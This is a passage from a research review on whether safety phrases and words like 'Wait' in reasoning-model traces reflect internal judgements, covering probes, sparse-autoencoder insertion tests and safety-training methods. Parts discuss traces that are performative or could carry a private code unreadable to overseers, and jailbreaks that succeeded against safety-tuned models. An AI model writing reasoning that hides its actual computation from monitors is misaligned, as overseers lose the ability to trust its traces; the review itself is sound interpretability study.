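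The distinction between harmful and harmless requests is easier to read from the hidden states of larger models. A word-count classifier would have the same error whichever model processed the text, so the improvement must come from the hidden states. This is good evidence that they contain information beyond a list of alarming words, but it does not show that this information is completely independent of wording. The two requests in a harm pair still differ by a median of seven words, and larger models may simply represent the meaning of those words better.

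Removing every cue is also difficult. In two of the categories used to test the true-or-false probes, a classifier given only one statement at a time reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.61 because of spelling cues.

### Text-only baselines for reasoning traces

All of these experiments used prompts or fixed conversations. For reasoning traces, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* has the most extensive text-only comparison. It used a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be safe. Its main score was F1, which combines the share of "safe" predictions that were correct with the share of safe answers that the method found. The table shows results for the reasoning model s1.1-7B on 500-token traces.

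| Method | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the traces | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier on the whole trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |

The comparison with ModernBERT, a neural network that reads text, is the most informative because the researchers trained it for the same task as the probe. It came fairly close to the probe on HarmBench, but elsewhere it did much worse and its scores varied widely between runs, which suggests that it had trouble learning from the available data. A classifier based on word counts needs less data and might have been a stronger baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

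The probe's advantage also depends on the metric. For two DeepSeek models, the researchers report the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off. By this measure, a harmfulness classifier applied to the trace paragraph by paragraph did slightly better than the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly better for R1-Distill-Llama-8B (61.1 against 54.2).

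The human readers in the study had the same problem as the probes for malicious prompts. Those who had seen labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews afterwards showed that they had picked up on irrelevant cues, such as trace length and transition words.

A baseline also needs access to the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, compares probes with a classifier based on weighted word counts, the kind of baseline that the first-token refusal probe lacked. The probes beat the classifier only modestly before the model reasoned and by a wide margin afterward, which *Why2Speak* takes as a sign that reasoning adds information about the decision. But the classifier was given only the prompt, whereas the later probes could also draw on the trace. If the trace contained a phrase like "I should stay out of this",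 the hidden states would reflect it and the classifier would miss it.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), on how models prioritise competing values, has a fairer design. Its word-count classifier is given the request and exactly the part of the response available to the hidden-state measure, so a probe's advantage can't come from access to more text.

### Inserted tokens and "reasoning features"

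The most thorough insertion tests so far are on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Several research groups had looked for "reasoning features" by finding SAE features that are more active on reasoning traces than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features track reasoning or only its vocabulary. They used 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning traces. The models included R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

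For each configuration, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. In the main experiments, their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which is usually considered a medium to large effect.

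The researchers then found the tokens that activated each candidate feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several methods, including adding three tokens at the beginning, scattering tokens through the text and inserting short phrases. They classified each feature by the strongest effect that any method produced. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the candidates became significantly more active.

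That range includes effects as small as a d of 0.2. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of candidates showed large effects, with a d of at least 0.8. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on mathematical traces, 77 of the 100 candidates reacted to insertion, and 46 reacted strongly.

Features that passed the insertion test went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro read the texts that activated a feature, proposed a pattern that the feature responded to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and it counted if the feature's activation reached at least half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second kind was a paraphrase of a reasoning trace that kept the meaning but changed the wording, and it counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each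 kind.

None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to formal phrases like "We are given".

The second test is very demanding because it is designed to find exceptions. Even a useful detector of reasoning would probably have three misses and three false alarms somewhere. The experiments also don't include a feature already known to represent its concept well, so they don't show whether any feature can pass. The result is strong evidence that no tested feature reliably indicates reasoning, but weaker evidence that none carries any information about it.

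Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in one model. They report that accuracy changed little or fell, with one feature cutting GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. That feature can clearly affect the output, but we can't tell from the drop whether amplifying it disturbed the model's reasoning or only its writing.

### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why an SAE might pick out cue words. They describe a hidden state during reasoning as

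h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that is the same in every trace, such as "Wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents what varies between traces, such as the content of the steps. It is random and spread evenly over m other directions, all at right angles to each other and to v₁. Its average squared length is 1, so the varying part of h has an average squared length, or energy, of b².

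The SAE in this model has one feature for each direction, so it could rebuild h perfectly. But it also pays for activity. It chooses feature activations z to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the feature directions, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations and λ is the price of activity. Because the directions are at right angles, the SAE can solve this separately for each one. If h has the value x > 0 in some direction, the SAE minimises (x − z)² + λz. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. Negative values work the same way, so every value moves towards zero by λ/2, and small ones disappear.

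The cue loses λ/2 once and keeps the rest. The varied part is divided among m directions, so a typical value in each is b/√m. As m grows, these values sink below the threshold and the SAE drops them. The theorem states that the average energy the SAE retains from the varied part is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√m / (2b)

Suppose λ/b is 0.5. With 16 directions, u is 1 and the bound is about 48% of b². With 100 directions, u is 2.5 and the bound is about 1.4%. The bound is loose, and the exact averages are about 15% and 0.24%. A cue as strong as the varied part (a = b) would keep 75% of its strength, or 56% of its energy, regardless of m.

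Similarly, SAEs that keep only the K largest activations retain at most a fraction (K/m)(2 ln(2m) + 2) of the varied part, or about 17% for K = 10 and m = 1,000.

The theorem distinguishes stable content from varied content, rather than words from meanings. If a model represented harmfulness along one direction shared by all harmful requests, that direction would be as stable as a cue word, and an SAE could keep it just as easily. The argument counts against an SAE-based account of safety only if the model represents harmfulness along many directions that change from request to request.

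### Limits of the SAE results

Ma and colleagues restrict their conclusions to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. Information about reasoning could be encoded nonlinearly, or distributed over many features that are each too weak or too mixed to pass the tests alone. A linear probe can combine thousands of weak signals, so it could succeed even if individual features fail.

They also stress that a word and the reasoning process it signals can be linked. If a model tends to write "Wait" when it is about to revise a step, a feature that responds to "Wait" can be a useful indicator of revision even though it represents only the word. Inserting "Wait" into web text breaks this link. The insertion may even create some of the process, because "Wait" suggests that a correction will follow.

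*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE to break down a direction associated with refusal in the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B. The features involved include ones for the standard opening of a refusal, apologies, bureaucratic language and hedging. All four describe how a refusal is worded rather than why the model refuses. However, the hidden states come from a very late layer, where we would expect features related to the upcoming words. The study also compares refusals with wrong answers, so it isn't specifically about harmful requests.

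### Harm words inserted into prompts

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ran the most direct insertion test for safety. They switched off the models' reasoning mode and added single harm-related words to prompts where the words had no role. On 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, adding one such word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. The rest of the request was unchanged, so these models' refusals depend partly on vocabulary.

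To see what happens inside the model, the researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". Subtracting the hidden state with the neutral word from the one with the harm word removes the effect of adding any word at all. They split the difference for prompt p and word pair w into four parts:

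D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw

Here μ is shared by all prompts and words, A_p depends on the prompt, B_w depends on the word, and I_pw depends on the combination of prompt and word.

The result depended on the token position. At the harm word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and the difference barely predicted whether the model would refuse (a rank correlation of about 0.2). At the last tokens before the answer, the shared part was twice as large as the word-specific part, and the difference predicted changes in refusal much better, with a correlation of 0.65 on new prompts and words.

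This weakens the idea that the hidden state at a word like "illegal" mainly encodes a general safety signal, as *SafeWork-R1* inferred from its Safety MI Peaks. In this experiment, the state mainly encoded which word was there, and the signal common to harm words appeared later. But Zhang and colleagues measured the state after the model had read an inserted word, whereas an MI peak uses the state from which the model generates the word. An irrelevant word also gives the model no reason to assess the request differently.

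However, the inserted words may have become part of the request. In a related experiment, the researchers added words with especially strong effects, mostly offensive ones, to harmless prompts, and refusals rose by 37 points. In 98.6% of those refusals, the response treated the word as part of the request. So if a safety measure rises after a word is inserted, the measure may be tracking vocabulary, or the word may have changed what the request seems to ask for.

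### Testing safety words in traces

As of October 2026, no known published study has combined these controls to test safety words in reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used prompts, Wu and Wei used base models, and Ma and colleagues looked for reasoning rather than safety. Their results show that a safety measure can fail in these ways, but they don't show that a particular probe on traces does.

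A suitable experiment would vary the request and the wording separately. The table shows invented average scores for two probes, on traces with and without a phrase such as "this could be illegal".

| Trace | Probe that follows harm | Probe that follows wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, with the phrase | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful request, phrase paraphrased away | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Harmless request, phrase inserted | 0.3 | 0.8 |
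| Harmless request, without the phrase | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most natural traces fall in the top and bottom rows, where the two probes have identical scores. Their scores differ only on the edited traces in the middle rows. For the probe in the left column, changing the request moves the score by 0.6 and changing the phrase moves it by 0.1. For the other probe, these numbers are reversed.

The edits would need their own controls. Inserting a neutral phrase of the same length would show how much any interruption changes the score. The paraphrase would have to express the same concern, because deleting "this could be illegal" removes an argument along with the wording. The hidden states would also have to come from a new pass over the edited text, and a model may process its own sentences differently from sentences it would never have written.

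## Hidden states behind self-reflective words such as "Wait"

Researchers can't directly check whether a model has internally judged a request harmful, but in mathematics and multiple-choice questions they can track which answer it would give at each point in its trace, and with what probability. If "Wait" and "Hmm" reflect doubt, they should appear where the answer is uncertain or about to change. Merely learned wording should also appear where the answer was settled from the start. In the studies so far, expressions of doubt are more common in traces with an uncertain answer, but individual ones don't reliably coincide with changes in the answer.

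### Decoding the answer before the model gives it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B during reasoning in three ways. They trained a probe to predict the final answer (A, B, C or D) from the hidden states up to a given point in the trace. They also cut the trace off at that point and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text up to that point and report whether it indicated a final answer.

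An ordinary linear probe, which reads one hidden state at a time, hardly worked. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions from 57 subjects that mainly require recall, it predicted R1's final answer 31.9% of the time, where chance is about 28%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. In simplified form, it computes

z = Σₜ aₜhₜ, with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

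and predicts the answer from z. Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and q is a vector learned in training. This probe was right 88.0% of the time, and a copy trained on random labels only 28.2%. The current answer is therefore not readable in the same way from every hidden state. That leaves room for the claim that a few tokens, such as those at MI peaks, carry most of the information, but Boppana and colleagues don't report whether the probe gives extra weight to words like "Wait".

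On MMLU-Redux, both the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before Gemini could find a commitment to an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For R1, the average difference in slope between the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text and its decodable answer differed noticeably even on hard questions.

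Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" if it reads like a search for an answer that the hidden states already contain. One example is a multiple-choice question about what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% confidence to option B before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

The gap between the probe and the reader, Gemini, results partly from the instructions. The researchers told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to report no answer if the text did not clearly commit to one. The gap therefore shows that the model had not clearly stated its answer, but it does not show that an outsider would have been unable to guess it.

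The rest of the trace can also be useful after an early answer, because it can check the answer without changing it. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), between 32% and 67% of reasoning tokens on harder benchmarks came after the predicted answer had changed for the last time. But the last change can be identified only after the trace ends.

### Answers that precede the written reasoning

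Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions. Their probe is the difference between two averages,

w = μ_yes − μ_no

where μ_yes is the average hidden state before a "yes" answer and μ_no the average before a "no". A new question gets a high score if its hidden state points in the direction of w. The table gives averages over the five models. The last two columns start from correct answers and show how many changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a misleading version.

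| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Changed by ellipsis | Changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.910 | +9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

Probes had the most trouble predicting the answer before the reasoning on logical deduction, where reasoning also helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers during the reasoning. But the link between the two results is loose. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, and Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from reasoning on logic (24 points), also had the best early probe on logic, at 0.878.

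To test whether the direction w influences the answer, the researchers added it to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. In one case, a model switched from the right answer to the wrong one on a question about Lionel Messi and justified it by calling him a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which suggests that the direction can affect the answer directly rather than through the written argument.

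However, the intervention also covered the answer tokens, so it may simply have made one answer more likely. Steering also damaged the reasoning in many cases. In a random sample of 200 changed answers, an automatic judge found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, and the early probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, where its AUROC was above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect even on anachronisms, so the experiment provides no evidence that the model used the probe's direction, although the answer could be decoded before the trace. Similarly, Ri and colleagues decoded a refusal signal at the first token of the trace, but decoding it doesn't show that the model used it.

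### Whether written doubts coincide with changes in the answer

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark the steps (paragraphs) in which a model corrected itself, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. Gemini's instructions gave "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm" as typical signs, so these steps largely correspond to self-reflective tokens. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence in an answer was at least 90% from start to finish, which were 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux.

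R1 expressed 2.0 doubts or realisations per 100 steps in these confident traces and 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The words are therefore related to the model's uncertainty about the answer, which is the best evidence here that they are more than a habit of style. But the comparison doesn't hold the question constant. Hard questions may produce both an uncertain answer and more cautious prose, without the uncertainty causing the caution.

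The paper's abstract states the finding more strongly, describing such steps as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. R1's overall rate was 3.8 per 100 steps, which implies that about 15% of its doubts and realisations came from traces in which the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%. The remaining traces need not contain a large shift either, since a trace in which confidence stayed at 85% throughout would also belong to that group.

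Timing is a stricter test. The researchers checked whether R1 wrote a doubt within ten steps after the probability of its leading answer changed by at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a change as it did otherwise. On GPQA-Diamond, where its answer does develop during the trace, there was no such relationship. In the other direction, the answer changed about as often after a written doubt as it did otherwise on both datasets.

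The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. Boppana and colleagues report in the main text that its expressions of doubt tend to come before changes in the answer. In the appendix, however, they report that these are more likely after a change on MMLU-Redux (59% of windows, against 35% without a change), and they find the opposite on GPQA-Diamond. They also find that the results depend heavily on the window and threshold, and conclude that there is no simple local pattern.

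On one question about Python, the probe favoured the answer for Python 2 until R1 identified the question, at step 38, as being about Python 3. The text and the decoded answer then changed at about the same time. This case shows that a written realisation can accompany a real change in the answer, but the timing data suggest that it often doesn't.

### "Wait" before and after the answer emerges

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability of "Wait" at the start of each paragraph, where the reasoning can continue in different ways. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability was 15.4% in traces that ended in a correct answer and 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong one. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, with 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in wrong ones.

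These numbers may partly explain the trouble with timing. Suppose a model is equally doubtful at the start of every paragraph and has a 25% chance of beginning each one with "Wait". The first "Wait" will then come, on average, in the fourth paragraph, even though the model's doubt has not changed. Random sampling determines where the word appears, so its position can be a poor guide to when the doubt arose.

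Hwang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer by cutting the trace off at successive points and asking the model for the answer. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the probabilities of the digits, each given the ones before it. Digit probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give the answer a probability of 0.36. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability tended to jump. They placed the jump at the point with the largest increase from the average of the previous four measurements to the average of the next four.

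"Wait" often appeared near the jump. Before the jump, it tended to introduce another approach ("Wait, but actually ..."), and afterward it tended to introduce a check of a result the model had already reached ("Wait, but let me double-check ..."). Since the word is used in at least two different situations, a single hidden state meaning "doubt" is unlikely to underlie all its uses.

A comparison between two models gives some support to the view that "Wait" is learned wording. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B started from the same family of models but learned from only about 1,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1. s1.1-32B wrote "Wait" about 1.5 times as often before the jump in the probability of the correct answer, but a "Wait" in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next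 384 tokens. s1.1-32B apparently learned to write "Wait" from its training traces without learning to use it as the DeepSeek model does.

The difference could also arise because s1.1-32B is the weaker model, with an average accuracy of 70.2% against 81.0% on three benchmarks. It may produce "Wait" after real mistakes just as often but be worse at fixing them. Measuring whether its answers were more often wrong just before "Wait" than before other words would help separate the two explanations.

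### Correctness probes and directions for reflection

If a model can represent doubt, its hidden states should contain information about whether its current answer is right. Cox and colleagues describe how Zhang, Chen and others trained a small neural network on hidden states to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, and used it to end the reasoning early. The attention probe from *Reasoning Theater* can also be used to stop early because its confidence closely matches its accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and preserved 97% of R1's performance.

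Such probes show that information related to correctness can be decoded from hidden states. They don't connect that information to self-reflective tokens, since they work whether or not the model writes "Wait". They also don't establish that the model itself evaluates its answer, because a probe could do well by detecting that the problem is hard or that the preceding text contains many false starts. If a representation of doubt leads the model to write "Wait", the probe's predicted chance of being correct should be lower just before "Wait" than just before "So" in the same trace.

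*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looked for what leads R1-Distill-Llama-8B to produce the word "wait". The researchers trained crosscoders on this model and its base model. Crosscoders resemble sparse autoencoders but describe the hidden states of both models with a shared set of features. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait" and found a small set that raised or lowered it. Intervening on these features produced different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

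The method selects features for their effect on the probability of "wait", so the features it finds will influence the word by design. The range of behaviours suggests that some features do more than that. But these behaviours could follow from the word itself, because text after "Wait" in the training data usually starts again or double-checks. A useful test would be to amplify a feature while blocking "wait" and its synonyms. If the model still went back over its work, the feature would control reconsideration as well as the word.

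A feature that controls reconsideration does not necessarily represent doubt, since steering it can make a model double-check an answer that it already has right. To count as doubt, the feature would also have to be more active, without any steering, when the answer is uncertain or wrong. According to Cox and colleagues, Venhoff and others found directions for backtracking and for estimating uncertainty in reasoning models, and the same requirement applies to these. A direction that only separates backtracking text from other text could reflect the behaviour, its vocabulary or its cause.

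### Whether "aha" moments improve answers

Written self-correction might be useful whatever causes it. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected over a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models while training them with reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a change of strategy, and agreed well with human annotators. It judged only the text, so it could have missed changes that the reasoning model didn't put into words.

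Changes of strategy occurred in 6.3% of traces. For the smallest model, traces with a change were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one. Most of this gap comes from mixing the tasks, because about 83% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed strategy.

In mathematics, traces with a change of strategy were correct 14.4% of the time, against 32.7% for the others. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for the randomness of sampling, the difference shrank to 8.3 percentage points but remained clear, so problem difficulty doesn't explain all of it. Either the model tends to change strategy in attempts that are going badly, which would fit a representation of doubt, or changing strategy lowers accuracy. In crosswords, traces with a change were more often correct (20.1% against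 9.6%), though the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also defined an "aha" moment more strictly. A model at training stage k has one on problem q if

Pᵢ(correct) < δ₁ and Pᵢ(shift) < δ₂ at every earlier stage i, and Pₖ(correct | shift) − Pₖ(correct) > δ₃

A case meets the definition if the model used to fail at the problem and rarely changed course on it, but now does better when it changes course. The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ set how strict the definition is. Such cases were rare even with lenient thresholds.

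If changes of course reflected uncertainty, they should be more frequent when the model's next-token probabilities are spread out. The researchers measured this spread as the entropy H = −Σ p log p, averaged over the trace. An increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a change of course in crosswords but multiplied them by 0.58 in mathematics. This is evidence against a general link between changes of course and uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out a link at particular moments, because an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a brief rise, and entropy also reflects uncertainty about phrasing.

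Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to reconsider on its own. The researchers gave it each problem again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Because the researchers wrote the added sentence, the gain didn't require any prior doubt in the model. Some of the gain may also have come from the second attempt rather than the sentence.

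### Redundant checking

Models also write "Wait" when there is nothing left to check. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,023 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to mathematics problems. These contained an average of 106 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", and wrong responses contained twice as many as correct ones. Longer responses have more room for such words, so the count alone is weak evidence of doubt.

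When the researchers made these words much less likely, accuracy on the MATH500 problem set hardly changed, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%. Many of this small model's written doubts therefore did not help it solve problems. In larger models, however, Hwang and colleagues found that suppressing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" lowered the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 81.0% to 77.3% and that of QwQ-32B from 74.7% to 70.1%, though s1.1-32B improved slightly.

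One reason for the repetition is that each "wait" makes another more likely. Ding and colleagues took 100 responses that contained no "wait" and inserted one. The probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. The absolute probability may still be low, since a hundredfold increase from 0.01% gives only 1%. But the result shows that inserting the word can start a run of doubts without any change in the problem or the quality of the solution. Later doubts in a trace are therefore weaker evidence of uncertainty than the first one.

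They also report an average probability of 0.88 for "wait" at 492 places where the model wrote it, and they interpret this as overconfidence in the word. These places came from the responses with the most occurrences of "wait", so a high average is unsurprising.

Reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves without appearing to doubt their answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that when models always chose the most probable token, most got stuck in loops more often on hard competition problems than on easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more often on easy problems. They frequently found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences about presenting it.

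Models probably produce self-reflective words before reasoning training. Ding and colleagues cite work by Liu and others suggesting that these words already occur in base models and that reinforcement learning only makes them more active. The traces collected by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also suggest this, since changes of strategy did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, though their prompts invited the models to reconsider from the beginning. If the words come from ordinary text, a model can produce them before it has learned to use them for anything. They may still reflect an internal state, because people often write "wait" just after noticing a mistake, and a model that predicts such text well may have to detect mistakes too.

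### Reasoning tokens as state

In the State over Tokens view of Levy and colleagues, the tokens of a reasoning trace carry the computation forward without describing it. If so, "Wait" could be neither a report of an internal state nor mere style. Levy and colleagues compare a model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words have to be useful for the next interval, but they needn't record how the person arrived at them, and they could be in a private code.

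Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers as a mathematical example. Each number in this sequence is a sum of products of the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth number writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute 42, since 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42, but the written sequence doesn't show how it combines them, or even that it multiplies. They call reading the sequence as a full account of the process the misconception of completeness.

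A second program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. It adds 10 to each result before writing it, subtracts 10 from each number when reading the sequence, and subtracts 10 from the last number to report 42. The written numbers are all wrong at face value, but the program's final answer is correct. The misconception of shared meaning is the assumption that the program uses the numbers the way a human reader would interpret them.

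On this view, a "Wait" can be useful even if no state of doubt came before it. It might make the next steps more likely to revisit an assumption, which would fit the gain from the added sentence in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment. So if the decoded answer doesn't change before "Wait", that doesn't prove the word has no effect on the reasoning, because the effect may come later.

Levy and colleagues don't test their conceptual framework with experiments, so it shows only that tokens could have a private meaning. The study by Cox and colleagues provides evidence that models often read their reasoning much as people would. GPT-5 wrote misleading arguments for the study by making small changes, such as adding a negation, and on anachronisms these arguments reversed between 52% and 78% of correct answers, depending on the model. A model that used the text mainly as a private code would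 have been unlikely to follow the English meaning of GPT-5's edits.

But those edits changed factual claims, whose meaning matters directly to the answer. "Wait" makes no factual claim, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model interprets it. The hundredfold effect of inserting a single "wait" could mean that the model treats the word as a sign that something is wrong, or only as a sign that the text belongs to a genre where "wait" is common.

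## Comparisons of models before and after safety training

Researchers know which texts and rewards they used in safety training, so they can tell where some safety words come from. Comparing models before and after this training also helps test what the words reflect. If the words accompany an assessment of harm, training that adds them should also change the hidden states and help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas a learned style could spread without either change. In the published comparisons, wording, hidden states and behaviour have often changed independently of one another.

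### How safety wording gets into traces

The usual starting point is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024. Ri and colleagues describe it as training a model to reason over explicit safety principles before it makes a safety-critical decision. By early 2026, other research groups had developed several related methods for open-weight models.

Some of these methods fine-tune a model on example traces, so it learns to reproduce their wording. STAR-1, a dataset from 2025, has 1,000 traces that classify a harmful request, recall a usage policy and explain how the request violates it. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, reprint a trace about hiring a hacker that includes the remark "Hmm, that's a pretty serious request" and cites a numbered section of the policy. They also show a trace from a model that they trained partly on this data. When asked for help with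 malware, the model refers to "the policies" and to a heading called "Malicious Acts", although the user mentioned neither. That vocabulary almost certainly comes from the training traces.

R1-ACT uses an even more rigid template. It pairs each of its 959 harmful instructions with a short trace that labels the instruction harmful and includes the words "no further consideration is necessary". ThinkSafe instead trains the model on traces the model generated, so most of the wording is the model's own. It inserts a refusal-style opening for harmful prompts and uses a classifier to remove unsafe results before training.

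Training with rewards can also make safety wording more common. STAIR fine-tunes a model on 20,000 examples, then runs three rounds of training in which the model learns to prefer the better of two sampled responses. SafeWork-R1 rewarded safe answers and afterwards found more words such as "Avoid" at the MI peaks.

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the safety reasoning itself. They first fine-tune a model to begin its traces with a paragraph of safety analysis. During reinforcement learning, a judge scores whether the detail in this paragraph suits the complexity of the request. The model has to write the paragraph for harmless requests too, so that it doesn't learn to skip the analysis when a request looks innocent. After such training, the presence of safety language reveals little about the request, though the conclusion of the analysis might.

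The case for this reward rests partly on a correlation between safety reasoning and refusal. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B, safety-related sentences made up 36.8% of the tokens when the model refused requests from SorryBench, a set of harmful prompts, and 17.6% when it complied. Wei and colleagues conclude that more safety reasoning makes a model more robust. But refusing also requires less planning than answering, which would raise the share of safety sentences even if they had no effect on whether the model refused.

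They also offer a theorem. It treats a prompt as the average of one harmful concept c₀ and k harmless ones:

x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

For the model to refuse, the number of safety statements must grow at least in proportion to k. The proof can't show that safety words reflect an internal assessment, because the theorem's setup assumes they do by equating each statement's judgement with the activation of neurons that control refusal.

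### SafeKey and the key sentence

In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a training method around one sentence of the trace. They noticed that reasoning models usually begin by restating the user's request, and that the next sentence, which they call the key sentence, tends to indicate whether the response will be safe. "Hmm, this is concerning" usually leads to a safe response, while a sentence that starts planning an answer usually leads to an unsafe one.

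To check this pattern, the researchers read 30 responses to harmful requests from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 30 from the same model after fine-tuning on STAR-1. All 60 began with a restatement. A key sentence that indicated whether the full response was safe followed in 26 of the original model's responses (86.7%) and in all 30 of the fine-tuned model's.

The sample is small, and the difference of four responses could be due to chance. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears. On the full set of 100 requests from which the sample came, the fine-tuned model gave an answer with the highest harm score only 3% of the time, so almost any sentence would have come before a safe response. The researchers also don't say that they hid the rest of the response from the annotators, so what followed the key sentence may have influenced how they read it.

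A further test used 148 restatements from jailbreaks that had succeeded against the fine-tuned model. Given only the restatement, the same model judged 80.4% of the requests unsafe, and GPT-4o judged 59.9% unsafe. The model could therefore often recognise the danger in its own restatement when asked, although it had complied with the jailbreak. However, all 148 requests were harmful, so a judge that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

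Zhou and colleagues then added two objectives to ordinary fine-tuning. One trains two small classifiers, called safety heads, to predict whether the request is safe. Each applies a single linear layer to an average of last-layer hidden states:

S₁ = H₁(average over the request and its restatement)
S₂ = H₂(average over the restatement only)

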